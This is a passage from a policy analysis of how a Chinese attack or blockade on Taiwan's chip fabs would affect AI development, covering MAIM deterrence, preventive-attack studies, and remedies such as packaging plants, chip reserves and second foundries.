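Wildeford and Delaney also point out that governments treat AI training as normal business and missile attacks on data centres as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes. Attitudes have already changed a little for other reasons, since Iran's drones hit Amazon's sites in March 2026. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. But Iran was retaliating against two countries that were already bombing it, not trying to stop an AI project.

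### What the rival gains by complying

Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A country that gives up its AI project to avoid an attack loses about as much as it would in the attack, so it may as well carry on and hope the threat is a bluff. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. It might push the rival towards safer methods or make it spend money on protection, and if the rival still pressed on, everyone would know its intentions.

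Complying with a threat to fabs could set back a country's AI programme more than the attack would, because complying means halting the programme, while a country that loses its chip supply can keep training models on the chips it has. The pressure to comply would have to come mainly from the wider economic damage, which makes the threat more one of punishment than of denial.

A simple example shows how much depends on what the threatening state does with its own AI. Suppose a government values the possible outcomes as follows:

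- 100 if it races and nobody attacks;
- 70 if both sides hold back;
- 40 if it races and loses its fabs;
- 30 if it holds back and the other side keeps racing.

If the chance of an attack is q, racing is worth 100 − 60q on average. If the other side would also hold back, complying is worth 70, so the government should comply when q is above 50%. If the other side would keep racing, complying is worth only 30, which is less than the 40 from racing into a certain attack, so no threat would be enough. The numbers are invented, but the threat fails in the same way whenever a government fears falling behind more than it fears losing its fabs.

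The formal work is not encouraging either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China racing towards AGI, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Both countries' economies would grow most if they cooperated, but when they play the game once, they sabotage each other. Repeating the game, or adding "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes, makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that both sides share, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. Results like these depend on the payoffs chosen, but they suggest that a state would do better to pair its threat with an offer to restrain itself.

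Such an offer is possible. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own. Both sides would then need a way to check that the other was complying.

### Whether China would attack Taiwan to slow American AI

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) explains how AI could give Beijing a new reason to attack Taiwan. American export controls have weakened the silicon shield by cutting China off from Taiwan's best chips, and the American lead in AI depends largely on those chips. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they might see taking Taiwan as a way to unify the country and catch up in AI at the same time.

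They also describe "a shrinking window of opportunity". Once TSMC's foreign plants can meet more American demand, cutting off Taiwan will do less harm to American AI, so an attack meant to slow it would have to come before then. Several political dates fall in the same period. Xi Jinping has ordered China's forces to be ready for an invasion by 2027, the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

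The window is closing slowly, though. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought in August 2025 that the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and the construction dates given earlier support that view. The window may widen for a time, as American companies move to Nvidia's Rubin chips before plants in Arizona can make or package them. A Chinese planner looking at these dates would see no obvious last chance in 2027 or 2028, which weakens the case for hurrying, although a leader with other reasons to act in those years would find the AI argument a useful justification.

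An attack would probably not let China catch up, either. The United States would keep the chips it already has, and China would lose its own supply of Nvidia chips. By the earlier estimates, China would need between three and nine years to match the American total using Huawei's chips, even if that total stopped growing, and other plants could replace most of Taiwan's production in about four. An attack would do more to stop the American lead from growing than to end it. That might be enough for Beijing if it thought a much larger lead would be fatal.

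Beijing's motive for an attack would also depend on when it expects AGI. If AGI is a year away, the Americans already have most of the chips they will use to build it, and if it is ten years away, they will have rebuilt their supply by then. The motive is strongest if Chinese leaders expect the decisive stage in roughly two to six years, but it is unclear whether they expect it at all. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Beijing may be betting that talk of AGI is overblown, since it seems more interested in using AI in robots and other applications. They stress that politics will matter more than AI in any decision about Taiwan, and they list several reasons for Xi to wait, including a weak economy and doubts about his armed forces.

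In a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article, Sherry Hsiao argues that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance less for Beijing than for Washington. Xi has tied his legacy to the island, and China wanted it long before large language models existed. Hsiao adds that China seems to be planning an AI industry without Taiwan's help. The proposal to stop Chinese companies from using foreign foundries would make little sense if Beijing wanted Taiwan mainly for its fabs.

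This is a good argument against the idea that China would invade to capture the fabs, but a weaker answer to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who mainly worry that China would attack to keep the chips from the Americans. A China that no longer needed TSMC would find it easier to do that. Hsiao's other evidence is a better reply to them. China's AI companies have been catching up without a war. The release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model in July 2026 alarmed Washington and Wall Street, and by most accounts the American lead is a matter of months. As long as the gap stays that small, Beijing has little reason to risk a war to close it.

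If Hsiao is right about Beijing's motives, China would also struggle to use Taiwan's fabs as a threat against American AI. Washington would have to believe that slowing its AI would keep the fabs safe, but if China wants Taiwan regardless of AI, they would stay in danger whatever American companies did. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in US-China relations and warned of conflict if Washington mishandled it. An American promise to train smaller models would not settle that issue. Neither Hsiao nor Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that China has made such a threat against the fabs.

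A blockade would suit such a threat better than a strike, because China could tighten it gradually, lift it in return for concessions, and leave the fabs intact. But existing stocks cover about two months of normal chip deliveries, so American AI companies would see little effect at first. Taiwan would run short of fuel and other imports, and friendly governments would treat the blockade as an attack on the island, whatever Beijing said about AI. The United States would probably have to decide whether to break the blockade before a chip shortage had slowed any AI project.

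### How likely a preventive attack is

The most systematic study of the danger is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), which RAND later published in revised form as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It identifies the variables that push a state towards preventive war and applies them to AGI in three scenarios. It finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state with AGI would be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a state without AGI would be to attack to stop a rival from getting it.

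A Chinese strike on Taiwan to slow American AI would be less likely than an American strike on China's fabs to preserve an AGI monopoly, probably because the two states would face different odds. A country that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent to prevent something that might never happen. A country with AGI would know what the technology could do and might have new weapons to use. Striking fabs also suits the leader's purpose better, because a state that wants to stay ahead for years gains more from stopping its rival's growth than from a temporary shutdown.

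The odds of an attack depend heavily on what leaders believe. Import AI, a newsletter that discussed the RAND study, described an awkward choice for government advisers. Convincing leaders that AI is about to change the world may make an attack more likely, but keeping them ignorant hardly seems wise.

RAND's own exercises suggest the same thing. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. People in an exercise don't face the consequences of bold advice, and these participants were advising Washington, so the result is only weak evidence of what Xi's advisers might say.

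In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. A state planning to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once could never rehearse the attack under real conditions, and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons around or keep its systems off any network. If Fearon is right, China could survive an American lead in AI without attacking anyone. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, replies in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, even if they are wrong. China's nuclear forces are growing quickly, which should make its leaders less fearful of American AI, but there is little public evidence of what they think.

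### Threatening China's own fabs

Some Americans have begun to discuss attacks on Chinese AI. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He assumes that AGI is close or already here and recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how to keep China from building it. The options include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and, if China made a surprise breakthrough, military strikes on the data centres that train and run its AGI. Stokes wants the government to consider strikes even before China has finished building AGI.

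His report calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war, according to the French technology site Developpez. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, thinks even this assessment is too favourable to strikes. He called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres over what China might do with them later.

Stokes's reasoning does not apply to fabs. In his scenario China has AGI or is about to build it, and the system runs on chips already in place, so destroying SMIC's fabs would not stop it. The strike would limit how many copies China could run a year or two later, which might matter a great deal if the two countries were competing to use AGI across their economies and armed forces. But a president willing to risk war over a Chinese breakthrough would want to stop the system itself. Stokes also suggests stealing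 the technology, which would do more to restore the balance than destroying a fab and be much less likely to start a war.

A strike on Chinese fabs would make more sense years earlier, while China was still building up its computing power. But at that stage the United States has a large lead and a less drastic way to keep it. Export controls already limit the machines and memory China can buy, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia if the controls keep out foreign memory. A threat to tighten them would be far more believable than a threat to bomb a nuclear power.

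The threat might deter China more later. If Beijing does stop its companies from using foreign foundries, nearly all of China's new AI chips will have to come from domestic fabs, and China will lose more if those fabs stop. For now, by the earlier estimates, a year after losing all of Huawei's production China would still have more than half of the computing power it had expected to have by then.

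China could also reply by attacking Taiwan's fabs. MAIM assumes that each side can hurt the other, but this exchange would hurt the United States far more than China. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and almost all of its new chips pass through Taiwan. An American threat against SMIC would invite China to threaten TSMC, and China's threat would be the stronger one until the United States had enough fabs and packaging plants of its own.

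### Deterring, delaying and provoking a war

If an attack slows a rival's AI programme, the threat of attack has failed as a deterrent, and the delay may not be worth the war that comes with it. People who discuss attacks on AI sometimes miss this and count any slowdown as a success for deterrence.

Delaney has put numbers on the chance that MAIM would slow American AI. His estimate rests on three premises:

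- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (60%).
- If both of these happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same figures also give the chances of the other outcomes:

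| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

In Delaney's premises, the United States backs down after China has already attacked, so the 25% is not the chance that a threat alone would work. He allows that Washington might foresee this and decide not to race, which would be true deterrence, but he gives no separate figure for that. The 17% includes the cases in which war seems most likely, so anyone who quotes the 25% in favour of MAIM should quote the 17% too. It is not the chance of war, however, because the United States might carry on in better-protected data centres.

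His estimate covers attacks on data centres, power grids and researchers, but none of the actions he lists targets a fab. The 70% would also apply to a threat to Taiwan's fabs, because it concerns only what China fears. The other two figures would change. Destroying the fabs would delay the growth of American computing power by far more than six months, but China could hardly do it without starting a war over Taiwan. Once the fabs were gone, the United States would gain little by backing down, because China could not restore them.

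To make the United States slow its AI programme by threatening Taiwan's fabs without attacking them, China would have to link the threat to AI, accept limits on its own programme, and persuade Washington that the fabs would then be safe despite China's claim to the island. The chance of all three happening in the next few years is, as a rough judgement, probably below 5%. It would rise if the two governments agreed on a way to inspect each other's data centres.

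American AI is more likely to lose its chip supply through a war over Taiwan that began for other reasons. Delaney notes that once such a war had started, Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish. If the fabs stopped and half of the installed chips were destroyed, then a year later American AI would have about a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

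## Measures that reduce the damage, and their effect on deterrence

A government or a large chip buyer may be unable to prevent an attack on Taiwan's fabs, but it can reduce the damage. The table lists six measures in a sensible order. Gains are measured in months of world AI chip output at the rate before the loss, over the first two years after all of Taiwan's plants stop. For comparison, substitute plants in the middle case of the replacement curves make about 2.9 months' worth of output in that time. Most of the costs and all of the gains are rough estimates. The gains also overlap, so they can't be added.

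| Measure | Cost | Time to effect | Output gained | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the scarcest stage | A few million dollars | 3 to 6 months, then yearly updates | None directly | The survey stops at direct suppliers |
| Fund a second site for it | About $7 billion for a packaging campus | 2 to 3 years | Up to 3 months | The site still needs parts, packaging or engineers from Taiwan |
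| Qualify designs at a second foundry | $200 million to $500 million per chip | 1 to 2 years | About 1 month | The buyer places no regular orders there |
| Hold a reserve | $25 billion | 6 to 12 months | Half a month | The chips age, or have no servers and power |
| Secure tools and trained staff | A few hundred million dollars a year | 1 to 3 years | Up to 2 months | New lines start only when specialists fly in |
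| Agree who gets scarce chips | Little money | 6 months to 2 years | None, but urgent users get more | The agreement names no quantities |

### Packaging and second foundries

A survey today would find that packaging is the bottleneck. In the middle case, the share of wafer production outside Taiwan is 10 to 17 percentage points higher than the share of packaging for most of the first two years. Packaging lines already running, with room for all the extra wafers, would add roughly 13% of normal output every month, or about three months' worth over two years. That would double what the substitute plants produce. Amkor puts the cost of its new campus near Phoenix at $7 billion and expects to start production a little over two years after breaking ground in October 2025.

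Once enough packaging plants open, something else will be in shortest supply, so the survey needs repeating. According to Fan, David Feith, the former National Security Council official, told a forum in Taipei that relocation also has to cover circuit boards and older kinds of chips.

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing, but its designers never meant it to end US dependence on Taiwan or China, according to ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*. Kim was chief economist of the office that ran the programme. A subsidised fab can therefore meet the programme's goals and still leave AI companies without chips after a loss of Taiwan. A stricter test is whether a site could keep delivering finished chips for six months with no cargo or staff from Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona fab would fail this test for Blackwell chips, because the wafers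 go back to Taiwan for packaging.

Redesigning a chip for a second foundry costs far less than building a plant. If Nvidia did this before a war, Samsung or Intel could deliver the first chips about three months after the loss instead of 21. In the middle case, Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Japanese fab together supply 5,000 AI wafers a month after two years, about 7% of the pre-loss total. Getting that supply 18 months sooner would add at most 1.2 months of pre-loss output, and only if the foundry can free the capacity and package the chips. The buyer also has to keep ordering from the second foundry, because a design that qualified in 2026 but never went into regular production would probably be out of date by 2028.

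### Staff, tools and priority rules

Trained staff are probably worth more than spare tools. The low and middle replacement curves differ by about two months of output over two years, partly because Arizona runs short of Taiwanese specialists in the low case. *Rebuilding the American edge* (Cheng, 2026) describes the Arizona project as an effort to restore technical expertise that the United States lost long ago. Managers are also a problem, according to *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii* (Chen, 2026). One interviewee told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the best graduates in Taiwan go to TSMC, while those in America go to Washington or Silicon Valley.

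Taiwan has few engineers to spare. About 5,000 people a year finish master's degrees or doctorates there in semiconductor-related subjects. Wu Cheng-wen, head of the National Science and Technology Council, told legislators on 8 December that this was too few, according to 蕃新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026). Premier Cho Jung-tai added that companies couldn't expect Taiwan to supply all the staff for their foreign plants. Hiring in the host country may slow a plant's start, but it makes the plant more useful if Taiwan is cut off.

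Agreeing in advance on who gets scarce chips could matter more to a hospital system or an army than a new fab would, even though it adds no output. American law already lets the government put defence orders ahead of others, and the European Union's 2023 Chips Act gives the European Commission a similar power over some plants in a crisis. Neither law applies to fabs in other countries. Governments were quick to keep scarce goods for themselves during this year's helium shortage, so a promise to consult one another would probably not hold. An agreement needs to fix each country's share before anyone knows whose plants will survive.

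### When a reserve helps more than a fab

Suppose a buyer has $25 billion, the average cost of each of the four facilities that TSMC's July commitment pays for. It can buy finished chips or build a fab. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The world spends about $50 billion a month on AI chips and the systems around them. (Nvidia's data-centre sales alone are about $36 billion a month.) The reserve therefore equals half a month of output, and buying it takes six months.
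- The fab takes 30 months to build and another 18 to ramp up steadily to 20,000 AI wafers a month. That is 27% of the 75,000 assumed earlier for the whole world.
- Plants outside Taiwan can package all of the fab's wafers, and the war doesn't delay its opening.

If Taiwan's plants stop L months after the decision, and L is between 6 and 24, the fab's output over the next two years, in months of world output, is

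0.27 × (L − 6)² / 36

| Time from decision to loss | Reserve | New fab |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 0 |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 36 months | 0.5 | 5.3 |

The reserve helps more than the fab if the loss comes within about 14 months of the decision. It also delivers its chips at once, while the fab delivers its chips late in the two years. A buyer who cares only about the first year after a loss is better off with the reserve if it expects the loss within about 26 months. A war that delayed the fab by a year would also move the break-even point from 14 months to 26.

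The packaging assumption matters most. If packaging plants outside Taiwan are already at capacity, the fab only adds dies that can't be packaged, and the reserve is better whenever the loss comes. A $7 billion packaging plant does better than either in the near term. A plant that opened after 27 months, ramped up over the next six and then added 10% of world output would beat a reserve of the same cost if the loss came more than about seven months after the decision.

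Public money goes further on a fab than on a reserve, because a company pays most of the fab's cost and sells the chips in peacetime, while a reserve ages and earns nothing. The United States gives a tax credit worth 35% of the cost of a fab, so $25 billion of credits supports about $71 billion of construction, or nearly three fabs. On that basis, the break-even point falls from 14 months to about 11.

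Money to prepare for a possible war in 2027 should go into finished chips, and into packaging and fabs if the planning is for 2030.

### America's production goals

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, proposed in September 2025 that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs. He argued this would make Taiwan safer because the United States could hardly protect the island while depending on it for nearly all its advanced chips. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her government had never discussed such a split and would not agree to it.

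The trade agreement the two sides signed in January 2026 sets no such share. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan will provide credit guarantees for at least another $250 billion. While a Taiwanese company is building an American plant, it can import 2.5 times the capacity it plans to add without paying any future chip tariffs. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company that used this full allowance would make 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%, of its American supply in the United States, somewhat below Lutnick's half.

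Even 40% is a long way off. The same document puts the American share of all wafer production at less than 10% in 2024, down from 37% in 1990. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecasts that planned investments will give the United States almost 30% of world capacity for chips below 10 nanometres by 2032 (Taipei Times, 2025). Arizona would have to make eight to ten times as many advanced wafers as it does now to match Taiwan's present output, and Taiwan is still expanding.

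A wafer production goal can also mislead, because wafers that the United States can't package would add nothing to its chip supply after a loss of Taiwan.

### Taiwan's limits on moving new processes abroad

Taiwan wants to keep the newest processes at home for as long as it can. After TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans in July, the cabinet promised to work to keep the company's most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Officials call the policy "N-2", which means that only technology two generations behind the newest can go abroad. They had earlier described a gap of one generation.

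Wu told legislators that the principle was not written down, but that the government had a representative on TSMC's board and the company had promised to stay rooted in Taiwan. He called the principle a consensus with the industry, and Cho called it a tacit understanding. Taiwan has related laws, including the National Security Act, a list of core technologies and the Statute for Industrial Innovation. But Liu Shu-pin, the opposition legislator who questioned the two men, objected that without a specific legal basis or penalties, companies could leave if Taiwan became unstable.

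Whether the policy holds in 2027 depends on whether trial production counts. Wu said that Taiwan would start on 1.4 nanometres in the second half of that year, when Arizona's 3-nanometre fab is due to open, so the gap would be two generations. But TSMC announced in 2025 that volume production at 1.4 nanometres (its A14 process) would begin in 2028. If Wu meant trial production, the gap in volume production would be only one generation for some months.

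The Taiwanese case for keeping advanced chipmaking on the island includes arguments beyond the silicon shield. Wu argued that companies would struggle to develop future processes elsewhere with the methods that work in Taiwan, and said the main fab for every advanced process would stay there. That fits TSMC's own reason for ramping up new nodes near its researchers. The industry also matters to Taiwan's security in its own right, a theme of Brookings' *How secure is Taiwan?*, which draws on conversations in Taipei.

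Some Taiwanese fear that American plants will hollow out their chip industry. Fan reports that Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, rejected this at the Taipei forum, saying the industry was doing better than ever. TSMC's plans support Miller for now, since most of its new plants will be in Taiwan.

The N-2 policy makes a loss of Taiwan worse for foreign buyers because they would have to fall back on chips one or two generations old, though these are still useful. Keeping nearly all packaging in Taiwan harms them more, and N-2 doesn't require this because it concerns chipmaking processes.

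### Whether dispersal deters an attack

Spreading production over several countries reduces what an attacker can achieve by hitting Taiwan, so it is a form of deterrence by denial. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that defensive measures of this kind don't depend on a threat of retaliation, because the attacker can see that the target has backups. But the defender pays most of the cost in advance, and protecting some parts of an AI industry may achieve little if the attacker can hit another, as with fabs in Arizona that rely on packaging plants abroad.

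Dispersal can only partly reduce the attacker's gain over the next few years. Even if preparation raised replacement from the middle curve to the high one, an attack would still delay the growth of computing power by more than two years.

The main argument against dispersal is that other countries may care less about defending Taiwan once they need it less. But the United States supported Taiwan before the island became important in chipmaking. It sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area during the 1996 crisis, when TSMC was still a small company. This shows that Washington had other reasons to help, but those reasons may not be enough today, because China's forces are far stronger and helping Taiwan would be much more dangerous.

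Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that investment in America could strengthen the silicon shield by tying American and Taiwanese companies more closely together. It could also weaken the shield later. American companies have more to lose from a war while the Arizona plants still need engineers, packaging and new processes from Taiwan than they will once those plants can run alone.

When American politicians threaten to take Taiwan's chip industry and then abandon the island, the threat alone undermines Taiwan's pro-American politicians and helps those who favour Beijing, according to another Stimson Center essay. The essay does not treat moving some production to America as a mistake.

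A rough condition shows what the dispute turns on. Dispersal strengthens deterrence if

d × B > p × W

where B is what slowing American AI would be worth to Beijing, d is the share of that gain that dispersal removes, p is the fall in the chance that the United States would fight, and W is what fighting the United States would add to China's losses. Suppose W is $2 trillion, p is five percentage points and d is 20%. Dispersal then strengthens deterrence only if slowing American AI is worth more than $500 billion to Beijing. The numbers are invented, but if Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons and cares little about American AI, B is close to zero and dispersal can only weaken deterrence or leave it unchanged.

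That situation seems more likely, so the best reason to disperse production is to limit the damage from a war. Dispersal would probably weaken deterrence only slightly, because the United States will depend on Taiwan until at least 2030 whatever it builds now.

New plants could also give China a reason to attack before they open, although its opportunity would shrink too gradually to create an obvious last chance. Designs for a second foundry and new packaging lines take effect sooner than fabs, so they leave less time for such an attack. Stratechery instead recommends giving China more to lose by letting Chinese companies buy from TSMC and banning sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs. The ban would make TSMC harder for China to replace.

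### Goldstein's case against fighting for chips

Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, has nearly the opposite worry from Taiwan's. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), he welcomes TSMC's American plants but fears they will give the United States a larger economic stake in defending the island. He writes that the investment may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection. In his view, protecting TSMC's fabs in Taiwan can't justify a war with a nuclear power that cares far more about the island than most Americans do.

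An older paper from Defense Priorities argues that a war between the United States and China would cost far more than any interruption of chip supplies. It doubts that American forces could deter Beijing if Beijing saw no other way to achieve unification, and warns that a military build-up might convince China to attack sooner. It recommends easing tensions to allow time to move chip production to the United States and its allies.

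Goldstein's argument about what to do once a war has begun is strong. Fighting over Taiwan would probably stop the fabs and might destroy them, so American forces couldn't save the chip supply by joining in. A promise to fight for chips also isn't very believable, because an invasion would remove much of the reason to keep it.

Goldstein's argument is less useful as a guide to policy before a war, because chips can justify efforts to prevent a war even if they don't justify fighting one. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that Washington use its dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for stability, both at home and in Beijing. Goldstein's argument also leaves open whether the United States should defend Taiwan for reasons other than chips, such as its alliances in Asia. If Washington publicly ruled out fighting for chips, Beijing might wrongly conclude that the United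 States wouldn't fight at all.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive disruption on the way to AGI rather than stake its security on getting there first. The idea comes from the Cold War. A country whose nuclear forces can ride out a first strike gives its enemy less reason to launch one and has less need to strike first itself.

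Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new military uses of AI by its rivals. Their strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review, resilience would involve hardening, redundancy and dispersal. The review also reports that Frelinger and Mueller reject MAIM's attacks on AI infrastructure because such attacks could cause catastrophic escalation.

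The nuclear comparison fits fabs only in part. Missiles that survive a strike can be used to retaliate the same day, and that threat deters the enemy. A surviving packaging plant can only keep American AI growing, so it discourages an attack meant to slow AI but adds nothing to the punishment for invading Taiwan. However, Mueller notes in his earlier chapter that most resilience measures pose little threat to anyone else. China has less reason to fear a packaging plant in Arizona than new American missiles in Asia.

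Rideout also conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. A country that secures its chip supply becomes harder to deter in that way. Mueller acknowledges that a state can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. The anonymous review adds that Beijing might take American efforts to secure the chip supply as a sign that Washington was preparing to break away and monopolise AGI.

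According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout relatively cheap. The review questions this because backups cost money and may slow innovation. For chips, either view can be right, depending on what is backed up. A packaging campus and a few second-foundry designs would cost perhaps $10 billion, less than a fifth of what TSMC plans to invest this year, but replacing Taiwan's newest processes would cost hundreds of billions.

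The review's strongest objection is that if AI began to improve itself within months, a country that had merely survived an attack might be too far behind to catch up. New chips would then arrive too late to help, so the country would need to protect its data centres as well as its chip supply.
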